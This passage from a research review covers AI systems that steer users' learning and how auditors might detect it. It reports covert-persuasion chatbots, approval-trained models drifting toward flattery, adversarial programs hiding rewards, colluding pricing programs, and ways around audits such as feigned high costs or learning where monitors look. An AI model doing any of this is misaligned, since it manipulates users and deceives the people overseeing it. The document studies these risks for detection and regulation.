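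The experiment's topic and the payments for using the assistant probably made persuasion easier than usual. Other features may have made it harder. Participants had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material, and they had used the assistant for only about four weeks. The researchers also changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to persuade.

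A company that pushed harder would risk annoying its users. People in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it detectably less during the experiment. Velez and colleagues also generated new replies, under the open-persuasion instructions, to 437 messages that had led to a covert argument. A program that predicts which replies people prefer scored the covert replies higher on average than the open ones. A chatbot trained on approval might therefore drift away from arguing openly without being instructed to, though the simulations suggest that it could drift toward flattery rather than covert argument.

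Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results from persuasion studies have not carried over into the real world. For political persuasion in ordinary use, the eight-week experiment is better evidence for this view than the absence of known cases, because covert campaigns might go unnoticed. The experiment is less relevant to purchases, bets or viewing time, where a company has a chance to influence people every time they use the service and can see immediately whether an attempt worked.

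### Users who manage their own recommendations

People can respond to a system that pushes too hard by leaving, or they can stay and try to change what it does. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people used a specially built music player. The researchers varied what they told people about the recommendation algorithm and how much people stood to gain from shaping its later choices. The paper concludes that people commonly try to influence the algorithm. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapt their behaviour to influence algorithms in everyday life. Some said they ignore things they like so that the system won't show them too many similar things.

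These users also act strategically, and the recommender learns from their choices. Someone who skips a song she likes gives up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later, much as players did in the market game. Lindström and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of foresight because its users respond only to the likes they have received. Both descriptions can fit the same person, who may post on impulse but choose her music with the algorithm in mind.

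Strategic users make a platform's learner model less reliable if it treats every click as a sign of taste. If a user skips a song for strategic reasons, the model treats it as one she dislikes, and the system bases its plans on preferences she doesn't have. This may not protect her for long, because if she skips songs regularly, a flexible model can learn to predict the skips and what she will play afterwards without representing her reasons.

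The survey also relies on self-reports and doesn't show whether people's tactics work. Users see only their own recommendations and have to guess how the algorithm responds to them, while the platform can compare the histories of millions of people. A user who guesses wrong may miss songs she likes without getting better recommendations.

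## Field and laboratory evidence from pricing and gig pay

A company that sets prices has many more chances to influence people than the covert chatbot had. Three practices can make people pay more, and public debate often confuses them. Competing sellers' pricing programs may learn to keep prices high. A seller may use personal data to estimate what a customer will pay. Or a seller may set today's price with an eye to how it will change what that customer accepts later.

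Only planning of this last kind exploits a buyer's learning, since the other two practices would work just as well if she stopped learning.

### How pricing programs come to charge high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two programs compete in a simulated market. In each round, both chose from 15 possible prices, and simulated customers bought from one, from the other or not at all. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. Each learned by a version of Q-learning that looks ahead:

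Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the pair of prices from the last round, a is the program's new price, π is the profit it earns, and s′ is the new pair of prices. The last term is the value of the best price the program could set in the next round, with δ = 0.95 in the main simulations. This term lets a program learn to accept less profit now if that leads to more profit later. The simpler rule for people pressing buttons has no such term.

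The programs ended up charging much more than they would have under ordinary competition. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is a monopolist's profit, their profits reached 70–90%, depending on how they learned and explored. The average in the main experiment was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to around 1.54. Both then raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. Undercutting reduced the program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in over 95% of cases. Economists call this pattern a reward-and-punishment scheme because the programs keep earning high profits as long as both keep prices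 high, and a price cut starts a price war.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a simpler market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, as long as the price is no more than 4. The competitive price is 1. Werner's best program charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charges 1.

When a pricing program and a rival seller both charge 4, they share the customers and earn 120 each. If the rival drops to 3, it gets all the customers and earns 180. In the next round the program charges 1, and the rival can do no better than charge 1 too, so each earns 30. After that, both return to 4. The rival has earned 210 over the two rounds, instead of the 240 it would have earned by staying at 4.

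Calvano and colleagues also tested the programs without the conditions such a scheme needs. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs could not remember past prices or gave little weight to future profits. This suggests that the high prices depend on how each program accounts for the other's likely response. The customers in these simulations bought according to a fixed formula and never learned, so the higher prices they paid came from the programs' learning, not their own.

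### A dispute about the price war

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) accept the high prices but question this explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then stopped them from learning further. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, a price war and a return to high prices again followed. However, in 960 of the pairs, the rival also cut its price when the researchers forced a program to *raise* its own. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so the recovery after a price cut is weak evidence for any particular cause.

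They then calculated the best possible plan against each frozen program. A one-round price cut usually didn't pay, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best plan raised profits by 17.5% on average. So the programs had not made undercutting unprofitable. They had just stopped trying other prices before finding a plan that worked. (This also makes a frozen pricing program a good target for a strategist that can predict it.)

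Calvano and colleagues reported much smaller losses from not playing the best reply, about 0.2% on average in their main experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe these as one-step losses, which would explain part of the difference. They also trained their main group of programs somewhat differently. A rule can punish any departure from an agreed price, so they don't claim that a genuine scheme must ignore price increases. The 17.5% figure is the more serious objection, because a punishment that leaves a profitable way around it doesn't deter a seller who looks for one.

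Other programs may learn better punishments. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern learning method that can set any price rather than choose from a list. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made one-round deviations unprofitable. In the rest, a seller could typically gain only hundredths of a percent by deviating. These figures don't settle the dispute because the 17.5% came from plans longer than one round.

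Frick's programs could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, while those of Calvano and colleagues took 850,000 on average at a typical setting. With one price change an hour, those rounds would take about six years and 97 years, respectively. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then have to coordinate with rivals it had not trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs, 80% of the price increase disappeared.

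Careful selection might solve this problem. In Werner's simulations, the 100 two-seller programs that would do best across many situations, not only against their training partner, had all learned the rule described above. Two companies that each picked a program by this standard could end up with compatible ones without any contact.

### Markets with both people and programs

Werner also had people set prices in the same market, either against each other or against the best program, which had stopped learning. The table shows average prices. The averages for markets with people cover three games, so they include rounds in which people were still learning.

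| Sellers | Average price (1 = competitive, 4 = monopoly) |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with a program made no significant difference to the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. With three sellers, a single program seems to have made the market more competitive, although that difference was only marginally significant. People also charged more with practice, and by their third game, groups of three people charged 2.40 on average, about as much as three programs.

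Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found that a single program among three sellers had the opposite effect. Their 309 participants chose between a high and a low price. The program started with the high price. After that, its chance of choosing the high price equalled the share of its rivals who had chosen it in the previous round. When participants didn't know whether a program was present, sellers chose the high price 34% of the time in markets with a program and 19% in markets without one. When participants knew, the figures were 28% and 26%, not a significant difference.

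The programs' rules probably explain why the two experiments had different results. Werner's program drops to the lowest useful price as soon as one of its two rivals is out of line, and inexperienced people often are. Normann and Sternberg's program still has a 50% chance of choosing the high price in that situation, which gives the others a reason to keep trying high prices. Choosing the high price in those cases meant that the program's owner earned significantly less than its rivals. A firm might therefore want its competitors to use such a program without wanting to use one itself.

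At the end, participants who had not been told whether their market included a program guessed how likely it was that it did. The average guess was 58% when there was no program and 46% when there was one. Participants seem to have taken cooperation as a sign that they were dealing with other people.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. German petrol stations must report their prices, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Nobody publishes which stations use it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices:

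- how many times a day it changed them;
- how fast it reacted to competitors;
- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil;
- how strongly it responded to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them around mid-2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted, reasoning that headquarters helps pay for the software. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the results in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted,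 but did not rise if only some did.

Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. If the gains came only from better demand prediction, those stations should have gained as well, so the software probably weakened competition. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This pattern resembles the price wars in the simulations.

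The evidence that the programs learned to coordinate is indirect. The researchers could not see the software or tell whether competing stations used the same product, and a shared supplier could coordinate prices without any of the programs learning to. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved. A 40% higher margin also raises the price of petrol by much less than 40%. If a station made 10 cents on a litre that sold for €1.50, the increase would add 4 cents, which is less than 3% of the price.

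### Prices set from personal data

In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies to explain how their products use personal information to set prices, a practice it calls surveillance pricing. In January 2025, its staff published early findings in the *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025), based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. These companies mostly supply tools and advice to the businesses that sell to shoppers.

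The tools range from setting egg prices for a group of stores to choosing which promotions an individual sees. Some sort customers into groups by what they buy, how they browse and how they move the mouse. Others reorder search results, which can raise what someone pays without changing any price. In one of the staff's examples, a shop that has identified a new parent puts expensive baby thermometers on the first page.

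That example and the others the staff use to explain the tools are hypothetical. The findings are good evidence that companies sell tools for setting individual prices or offers, but they don't show how often shops use them this way or how much more anyone pays. Some of the companies objected that their tools were not designed or used to set individual prices. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

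The commission voted 3–2 to let the staff publish, according to the FTC's press release. Commissioner Ferguson, who dissented, called the publication rushed and pointed out that the staff said they had much more to do to establish effects on prices.

Later that year, Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) tested actual prices. The campaign group worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union to recruit 437 people, who put the same groceries from the same store into their baskets on Instacart, a US delivery app, at the same time. After removing incomplete submissions, the researchers had prices from 193 people at five stores.

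Different shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items, with as many as five prices for some. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington cost between $3.99 and $4.79. For items with several prices, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and basket totals varied by about 7%. Fourteen of the shoppers did the test together in one conference room and got much the same result, so differences in location can't explain the gaps.

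Groundwork Collaborative says that a 7% difference could cost a household about $1,200 a year. But that figure compares a family that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest. If the app periodically reassigns prices at random, a family will sometimes pay more and sometimes less, so its yearly total will differ much less from its neighbours'.

The prices seem to have been random. The researchers found no significant link between what people paid and their age, sex, race or income. They also found no link with how often people had used Instacart, but they asked about this only in the Target tests, not in the three Safeway tests. A sample of 193 people could miss a small effect, and answers of "never", "sometimes" or "often" are a very crude summary of someone's purchase history.

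Instacart described the tests as "limited, short-term, and randomized", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Massive report discovers Instacart charges different prices at the same stores*. It also told CBS (2025) that prices never changed in real time and that ten retailers took part. The company ended the programme on 22 December 2025, within weeks of the report, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) attributes the decision to public anger, attention from Congress and an FTC investigation.

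The Instacart tests are well-documented experiments that reveal how sensitive shoppers are to price, not an example of prices set from personal data. Instacart bought the company behind the software in 2022 and advertised that the software could raise a store's sales by 1–3%. Random prices are also what a seller would need to build a learner model, because they would show whether people who pay less one week buy more the next. Groundwork Collaborative's findings give no sign that Instacart used them this way.

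### Planning around the price a buyer expects

People judge a price partly by comparing it with what they expect to pay, which marketing researchers call the *reference price*. A simple model moves this expectation r a fixed fraction θ of the way toward each price p that the buyer sees:

r ← r + θ(p − r)

This has the same form as the Q-learning update in the button task, with a price in place of a reward.

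Suppose someone visits a shop ten times for an item worth 8 to her. She starts out expecting to pay 4, and her expectation moves halfway toward each price she sees. She buys if the price is at most 1 above what she expects and no higher than 8.

A shop that considers only today's sale charges 5, the most the customer will accept. The price she expects then rises to 4.50, so the shop can charge 5.50 on the next visit, then 6, and so on up to 8. A shop that plans ahead shows her a price of 10 on the first visit. She refuses, but she now expects 7, and she pays 8 on each of the other nine visits.

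| Shop's prices | Revenue | Her gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50 | 30 |
| The most she accepts each time | 69.50 | 10.50 |
| 10 once, then always 8 | 72 | 0 |
| First item free, then the most she accepts each time | 45 | 35 |

Most of the damage in this example occurs even when the shop doesn't plan. It raises its price whenever the customer will accept more, and the price she expects rises too. Planning adds only 2.50 to the shop's revenue, but it eliminates the rest of her gain. Giving up the first sale earns the shop more only if she comes at least four times.

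Shops often show a higher price next to the one they charge. Instacart, for example, displays an item's original price struck through beside the sale price. If shoppers count the higher price as one they have seen, it can raise the price they expect without losing the shop a sale. But a genuine discount looks the same, so the display alone doesn't show that anyone intended this effect.

The free first item does badly because it leads her to expect low prices. Ordinary promotions have the same problem. If she expects 8 and the shop charges 4 for one visit, she will pay only 7 on the next visit and 7.50 on the one after. The sale costs the shop 5.50 in all, including 1.50 lost on those later visits. The shop should keep its sales rare, or hold them when they will bring in people who would not otherwise have come.

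In the theorem about selling to a learning buyer, free items help the seller because the buyer keeps a running total of her gains. The buyer in this example instead remembers prices, so free items make later items look expensive. A seller who wants to use an introductory offer as bait has to know whether customers track their total gains, remember prices, or stop checking the price once they have subscribed.

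Introductory offers and promotions are common, and most have an innocent explanation. A free month lets people try something they can't judge in advance, and a sale can clear old stock. To show exploitation, one would need evidence that the seller chose the offer for its effect on later choices, at the buyers' expense.

The tools that FTC staff describe come closest. In one example, a pharmacy sends discount codes to occasional customers who may be about to stop buying, but not to regular ones, because they are likely to buy anyway. The staff also report that suppliers can use a customer's response to an in-store promotion to decide which discounts she sees in an app, which makes the system closed-loop. However, the system could still be choosing the discount most likely to produce the next sale, as the betting company's models do, without predicting what she will learn from it.

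### Pay for ride-hailing drivers

The same thing can happen in reverse to someone who sells her work. Suppose a driver expects 10 for a trip, accepts any fare no more than 1 below what she expects, and moves her expectation halfway toward each offer. An app can offer her 9, then 8.50, then 8, and so on until the fare no longer covers her costs.

Veena Dubal, a law professor, interviewed and observed ride-hailing drivers in California. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), she argues that companies use data about individual drivers to pay them different hourly rates for much the same work. Drivers told her that they couldn't predict or explain their earnings, and some compared the job to gambling. Their accounts are good evidence of what it is like to learn from these pay offers, but drivers can't see what information the software uses. Uber has rejected her argument and says that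 it does not base individual drivers' fares on their past trips or earnings.

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues analysed pay records from about 1.5 million trips, shared by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. After Uber replaced more predictable rates for time and distance with dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell and Uber's share of fares rose. Pay also became harder to predict and more unequal between drivers. Uber has disputed the figures and says its UK drivers are guaranteed at least the minimum wage.

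A comparison of pay before and after a change can't rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same trips, and drivers who volunteer their records may not be typical. Even if dynamic pricing caused the whole drop, the company could have simply offered every driver less. To show that the system exploits drivers' learning, researchers would need evidence that a driver's offers depend on what she accepted before, and that the system sets them this way because of how she is likely to respond later.

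The FTC asked the public in January 2025 whether surveillance pricing had affected gig workers' pay, so the question was still open then.

### Waiting, comparing and switching

Buyers can make themselves harder to steer by checking prices elsewhere. In the example with ten visits, suppose the buyer also sees the item for 5 at another shop between visits, even if she never has time to buy it there. Each look lowers the price she expects. Showing her a price of 10 then fails, because by her next visit she expects only 6 and refuses to pay 8. In the long run, the first shop can't charge her more than about 6.50.

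This is also a reason to worry about prices that differ from person to person. A shopper has no reliable price to compare with if her friend sees a different price for the same eggs, or if her own price changes for reasons she can't see.

Waiting works when the seller responds with a better offer. A regular customer of the pharmacy in the FTC's example could stop buying for a while to collect the discount codes it sends to people who seem about to leave. This is strategic teaching, as in the market game. But if the pharmacy notices that some customers come back without a code, it may stop sending them codes. A driver who turns down low offers can't be sure of getting better ones either, and she loses income while she waits.

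The petrol study suggests that switching sellers can protect buyers. In small markets where only some stations had adopted the software, margins didn't rise, presumably because drivers could still fill up at a cheaper station nearby. The simulations are consistent with this, since both Werner's programs and those of Calvano and colleagues charged less when there were more of them. Drivers can switch without understanding how the software works, but switching doesn't help when every station within reach has adopted it.

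### What deployed systems are known to do

Researchers also disagree about how common learning programs are. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that Q-learning, which most of the collusion simulations use, is particularly important or widespread in real pricing. Werner is less sceptical, citing a pricing system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that uses a form of Q-learning and a discount system at a Chinese budget hotel group that uses reinforcement learning. Among third-party pricing tools for sellers on sites such as Amazon, 27% are described by their suppliers as learning by themselves, though suppliers have a commercial incentive to say so.

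For collusion, the best-documented fact about deployed systems is that margins rose at competing petrol stations that appeared to adopt pricing software. The evidence that the software learned to coordinate is indirect. Companies also sell tools that can use personal data to target prices and offers, and Instacart showed people different prices, but no study covered here links a higher price to a particular person's data.

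The claim that companies plan around what buyers or drivers learn has the least support. Reinforcement learning can account for later purchases as well as the next one, so the systems at Alibaba and the hotel group could in principle learn to shape what customers expect. Werner mentions these systems only as examples of reinforcement learning in use and gives no evidence that they do this. The claim that sellers exploit learning in this strict sense is still an inference from what their tools could do and what they would gain.

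## How to detect that a system is steering its users

An honest seller and one that plans around what its buyers learn can look alike from outside, because both may show a customer the same price. How much auditors can establish depends on what they can see.

| What auditors have | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system's outputs, seen through test accounts | Whether offers depend on a user's history | Whether real users change |
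| Logs of real users' choices and results | Whether rewards follow choices, and whether habits shift | Whether the system planned it |
| The system's objective and code | Which later outcomes the system gains from | Whether it has found a way to steer people |

Even a system's code may not show whether it is steering its users. Hartline points out that the source code of pricing programs that learned to keep prices high contains no sign of an intent to collude. The training objective can also be misleading, because a recommender trained only on the next click may still change its users, while one trained over a long horizon may simply serve them well.

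Auditors with access to the code can experiment on the system itself. They can give it two invented user histories that differ in one choice and compare what it offers next. They can also run the test for user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed, in which they retrain the system on simulated users whose tastes never change and check whether it learns a different policy.

### Counting the rewards a person should have found

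The two-button task allows a simple test that needs only a log. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained hid many of the unwanted button's 25 rewards in rounds when people were unlikely to press it. Suppose someone pressed that button in 30 of the 100 rounds. If the program had placed the rewards without regard to her choices, each press would have had a 25% chance of finding one, so she should have found 7.5 on average. The standard deviation is

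√(30 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 70/99) ≈ 2.0

The last factor, 70/99, is there because the program places exactly 25 rewards instead of deciding each round separately.

Finding only one or two would therefore be suspicious. The table compares a program that places rewards at random with one that puts all 25 rewards in rounds in which the person has a 10% chance of pressing the unwanted button. The figures for hiding are approximate.

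| Auditors flag anyone who found at most | Share flagged without hiding | Share flagged with hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reward | 0.05% | 27% |
| 2 rewards | 0.4% | 54% |
| 3 rewards | 1.8% | 76% |
| 4 rewards | 6.2% | 90% |

Testing the program is much easier than deciding whether it steered a particular person. Across 20 people with 30 such presses each, the average would almost always lie between 6.5 and 8.5 without hiding, compared with about 2.5 with hiding.

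Auditors have to count the rewards for each button separately. The total earnings of people who faced RaCaS, the winning program in the competition, would not have shown that the program was steering them.

### Innocent patterns that look like hiding

The calculation assumes that a reward is equally likely to fall in any round, whatever the person has chosen. A trend in the rewards over time can break this assumption. Suppose a fixed schedule puts 5 of the unwanted button's rewards in the first half of the session and 20 in the second. A person who tries things out early might make 24 of her 30 presses in the first half. On average, she would find 2.4 rewards in each half, or 4.8 in total. Even though the rewards don't depend on her choices, her chance of finding two or fewer is almost 7%, compared with 0.4% without the trend.

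Auditors can correct for this if they know where all the rewards fell, including the ones she missed. According to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, the task in the original experiment fetched its reward information from a server before each choice, so a complete record was possible. With such a record, auditors can calculate the expected number for each part of the session and add them up.

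But the correction also makes the test miss some real steering. The corrected test can detect a closed-loop strategist, which reacts to the person, but not an open-loop one. It would therefore miss the rule-of-thumb schedule, even though the schedule's designers chose its trend to steer people.

Users' bad luck can also make a program seem to be hiding rewards. If people try the unwanted button once and press it again only if they got a reward, everyone who pressed it exactly once found nothing, even if the program placed its rewards at random. Because people who find few rewards press less often, auditors who look only at users who gave up on an option will underestimate how often it gives rewards. Adding up the presses and rewards of all users removes most of this bias.

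Outside the laboratory, auditors aren't told how many rewards a system will give out, such as 25. To audit a shopping app, they would have to estimate how often each brand is normally discounted, then check whether a particular customer sees those discounts less often. They would also need to decide what counts as a reward, which is harder for a feed than for a button that pays a cent.

### Looking for the trace in the user

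*Attractor Inversion* (George et al., International Conference on Machine Learning 2026, apparently a workshop paper) looks for signs of steering in the user's behaviour. Its method fits a recurrent network with four hidden units to logs of choices and rewards, then calculates where the network's preference would settle if the same event happened in every round. This value is called a *fixed point* because another identical round would leave it unchanged.

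As a simplified example, let L be the logarithm of the odds that a person presses a certain button, so that 0 means a 50% chance. Suppose each unrewarded press changes L to 0.8L + 0.222. Starting from 0, L rises to 0.22, 0.40 and 0.54, and eventually levels off at 1.11, which the rule leaves unchanged.

In the two-button task, the fixed point for unrewarded presses of one button was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under the adversary. If these values are log-odds, as their units suggest, the chance of pressing a given button after a long run without rewards settled at 44% in ordinary play and 75% under the adversary. Randomly shuffling the labels produced a difference this large less than once in a thousand times.

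If the button in question was the target, this fits the adversary's need to keep people pressing it through long stretches without a reward.

Two published summaries of the work disagree about how far the change extends. According to one, the adversary reshapes the entire landscape of fixed points. In the other, George and colleagues report that only the fixed points for unrewarded presses moved significantly in the two-button task. The second account is more useful to auditors because they can learn from it where to look, but a strategist can learn the same thing.

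The go/no-go results show how far a fixed point can be from actual behaviour. For the shapes that called for holding back, the fixed point moved from −2.81 to +1.32, which in log-odds is a change from 6% to 79%. The tasks match those of Dezfouli and colleagues, whose participants made only about two more errors in 350 shapes under the adversary. If these are the same data, the large shift in the fixed point came with only a small change in behaviour. This can happen because a fixed point describes an endless run of identical rounds, and only one shape in ten called for holding back.

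A shifted fixed point also doesn't prove that the person has changed. A small network can represent only part of someone's history, and it fits best in situations that occur often in the log. Under the adversary's schedule, most unrewarded presses of the target come after a run of rewards has built up a strong preference. The person keeps pressing because of that preference, but the fitted network may link the persistence to the missing reward, even if the person would behave normally under another schedule. An unusual but honest promotion could shift the fixed point in the same way.

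George and colleagues also report that people's fixed points before steering predict how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. If susceptibility means how far a person's fixed point moved, much of this relationship could come from how the move is calculated. The move is the later value minus the earlier one, so an earlier value that happens to be high makes the move smaller. Even if the two values were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would be −0.71 and the slope −1. A better test would be whether the earlier fixed points predict something measured separately, such as how often each person chose the target.

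The method is only partly deployable, contrary to its description in the summary. Companies already have the logs, and fitting a four-unit network takes little compute. The proposed procedure calculates a fixed point for each user and flags users whose fixed point falls outside a natural reference range. But a clear difference between group averages doesn't show how often the method would flag an unsteered person. The reference range is also hard to find on a real platform, because every regular user has already spent months with the system being audited. If the prediction of susceptibility is accurate, a strategist could also use it to choose targets.

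### Auditing a seller's prices for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit for a different problem, pricing programs that keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. They call a seller's behaviour competitive if its prices are close to the best reply to the market it faces. Over T rounds, the audit estimates the seller's average swap regret, with prices as the actions and profits as the payoffs:

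R = max_σ (1/T) Σ_t [(σ(p_t) − c)·x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c)·x_t(p_t)]

p_t is the price in round t, c is the seller's cost per unit, x_t(p) is how much the seller would have sold in round t at price p, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another. The seller passes the test if R is close to zero.

A test based on ordinary regret would miss some high prices, as an example from the paper shows. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for their products are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose instead that the second seller charges 0.66. The first seller can recognise buyers who value neither product above 0.5, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

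The first seller then earns about 0.178 per buyer. Always charging the best single price would have earned it about 0.177, so it has no ordinary regret. But if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, it would have earned about 0.191. Its swap regret shows that it was holding back from undercutting its rival.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a test for ordinary regret can miss manipulation even when no seller has private information about buyers. In the paper's example, one seller manipulates a mean-based rival so that both charge high prices in a constant share of the rounds. Both earn more than they would in equilibrium, yet neither has ordinary regret. The first seller exploits its rival's learning, and buyers pay the higher prices.

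### What the price audit needs

The formula requires sales figures for prices that the seller didn't charge, so in the 2024 version of the audit, the seller's program must give every price at least a small chance in each round and record the price, the sales and the probabilities. If the program had a 10% chance of charging 5 and sold one unit at that price, the auditor counts ten units for that round and none for rounds at other prices. Over many rounds, this gives the right average.

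Such estimates need a lot of data. In Hartline's bound, the number of rounds required quadruples if the rarest price comes up half as often, or if the auditor wants to detect regret half as large.

The 2025 version no longer requires sellers to try every price. For prices a seller never charges, it assumes the highest regret compatible with the data. A seller can therefore avoid some prices and still pass, as long as its regret is low even under this assumption. If a program changes its prices slowly, auditors can also estimate the probabilities from how often it charged each price within a short period.

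Sellers may still pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than they do. Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units at a price of p. If each unit costs it 2, its best price is 6. If it charges 7.50 instead, it looks like a shop with a cost of 5 charging its best price. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of Q-learning sellers that had reached high prices. The audit caught them when it allowed only a narrow range of costs around the true one, but not when the range extended far above it. An auditor therefore needs independent evidence of what a seller's costs could reasonably be.

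### Why low regret does not clear a seller of steering

The audit takes the demand in each round as given. It checks whether the seller responded well to what buyers would accept, but not whether the seller's earlier prices changed what they would accept.

In the earlier example of the customer who visits a shop ten times, the shop that keeps raising its price to the most she will accept leaves her 19.50 worse off than a constant price of 5 would. Yet the shop has no regret, because it chooses the best price available on every visit.

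The shop that plans ahead does only slightly worse in the audit. It loses one sale at 5 by showing her a price of 10 on the first visit, so its total regret is 5 if its costs are zero. That averages 0.50 a visit over ten visits and 0.05 over a hundred, so the evidence gets weaker the longer the steering continues.

By contrast, the seller in the theorem who gives an item away in half the rounds would fail the audit. But the regret would come from charging too little, and a generous shop that gave items away would fail for the same reason.

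Auditors could run a more suitable test on logs of prices or recommendations. A system that plans ahead may have to lose something first, such as a sale at 5 or the clicks that the polarising recommender lost in the second quarter of its sessions. Auditors could look for users with whom the system repeatedly incurs such losses, and check whether it recovers the losses after those users' choices have changed. This wouldn't prove steering, since a system also loses money or clicks while it explores what people like. The test would also miss a short-sighted system that changes people as a side effect, like the shop that keeps raising its price.

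### Test accounts

Auditors can run two groups of automated accounts, which are programs that pose as users and follow a script. The groups are identical except that one accepts every offer and the other turns down the expensive ones. If the offers later differ between the groups, the system is reacting to past choices.

The 2025 test of Instacart couldn't show whether prices depend on a customer's history, because the organisers compared prices at a single moment and didn't control what each volunteer had bought before. Automated accounts could test this by building up weeks of controlled purchases or browsing.

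Random price tests would make the comparison harder. If they made the cost of identical baskets vary with a standard deviation of 3%, auditors would need about 140 accounts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference.

Scripted accounts can't show whether people change, because a script has no tastes or expectations to influence. Auditors could instead run accounts that learn, but the results would depend on the learning rule. For example, an audit that used Q-learners would have missed most of the effect of the adversary trained on people.

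### Holdout groups

A company can measure how a system affects people by keeping a *holdout group*, a random selection of users who continue to get a plain version while everyone else gets the system under test. Because the selection is random, a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the system.

The eight-week chatbot experiment from 2026 had about 2,500 people in its covert and ordinary groups combined, yet the margin of error for the shift in support for a monthly payment was still about 3 percentage points. To reduce it to 0.3 points, researchers would need about 250,000 people. A large platform has that many users, but few outside researchers could recruit that many.

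The comparison has to last long enough to capture later losses, because a short trial can make steering look beneficial to users. In the earlier subscription example, after the two cheap months the steered customers have saved 8 compared with customers who pay 8 every month. After four months there is no difference, and if the high price continues, the steered customers are worse off from the fifth month.

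To find out whether the system planned the effect, the company would also need a third group, whose version of the system treats users' tastes as fixed. It would have to measure something other than clicks or sales, which can rise when steering succeeds. Users in different groups may influence each other, for instance if steered users share more outrage stories with friends in the holdout group. This would make the system's effect look smaller than it is.

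### Access from outside

Researchers can sometimes study a system without the company's permission. The 2025 experiment on X used the researchers' own software, and the analysis of Uber's pay that year used records that drivers had shared.

Each approach gives only part of what an audit for steering would need. Software that alters a feed can't reveal how the platform's own system orders it. Pay records show what drivers earned, but to test whether offers depend on what a driver accepted before, researchers would also need the offers she turned down and those other drivers got at the same time and place.

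The company holds the most informative records, including the options the system considered for each user, the probability of choosing each one, and the experiments the user was part of. Outside researchers could use those probabilities to estimate what would have happened under other choices, just as the price audit estimates sales at other prices. A platform that always shows its top choice has no such probabilities to share, so it would first have to add a little randomness.

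### False alarms

A test that works well in an experiment can produce mostly false alarms if steering is rare. Suppose a program hides rewards from 100 of its 10,000 users, and auditors apply the hidden-reward test to everyone. If they flag people who found at most two rewards, they catch about 54 of the steered users and wrongly flag about 36 others. If they raise the limit to four, they catch about 90 but wrongly flag about 610.

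Auditors should therefore treat an individual flag as a reason to look closer, not as proof. If they suspect that a system treats everyone the same way, they can pool data from its users and get a clear answer from a small sample. Pooling everyone works poorly when a system targets a few people, as the chatbot in the feedback simulation did when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. Auditors then need a good guess about who the targets are so they can pool data from those users alone.

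### When the strategist knows the test

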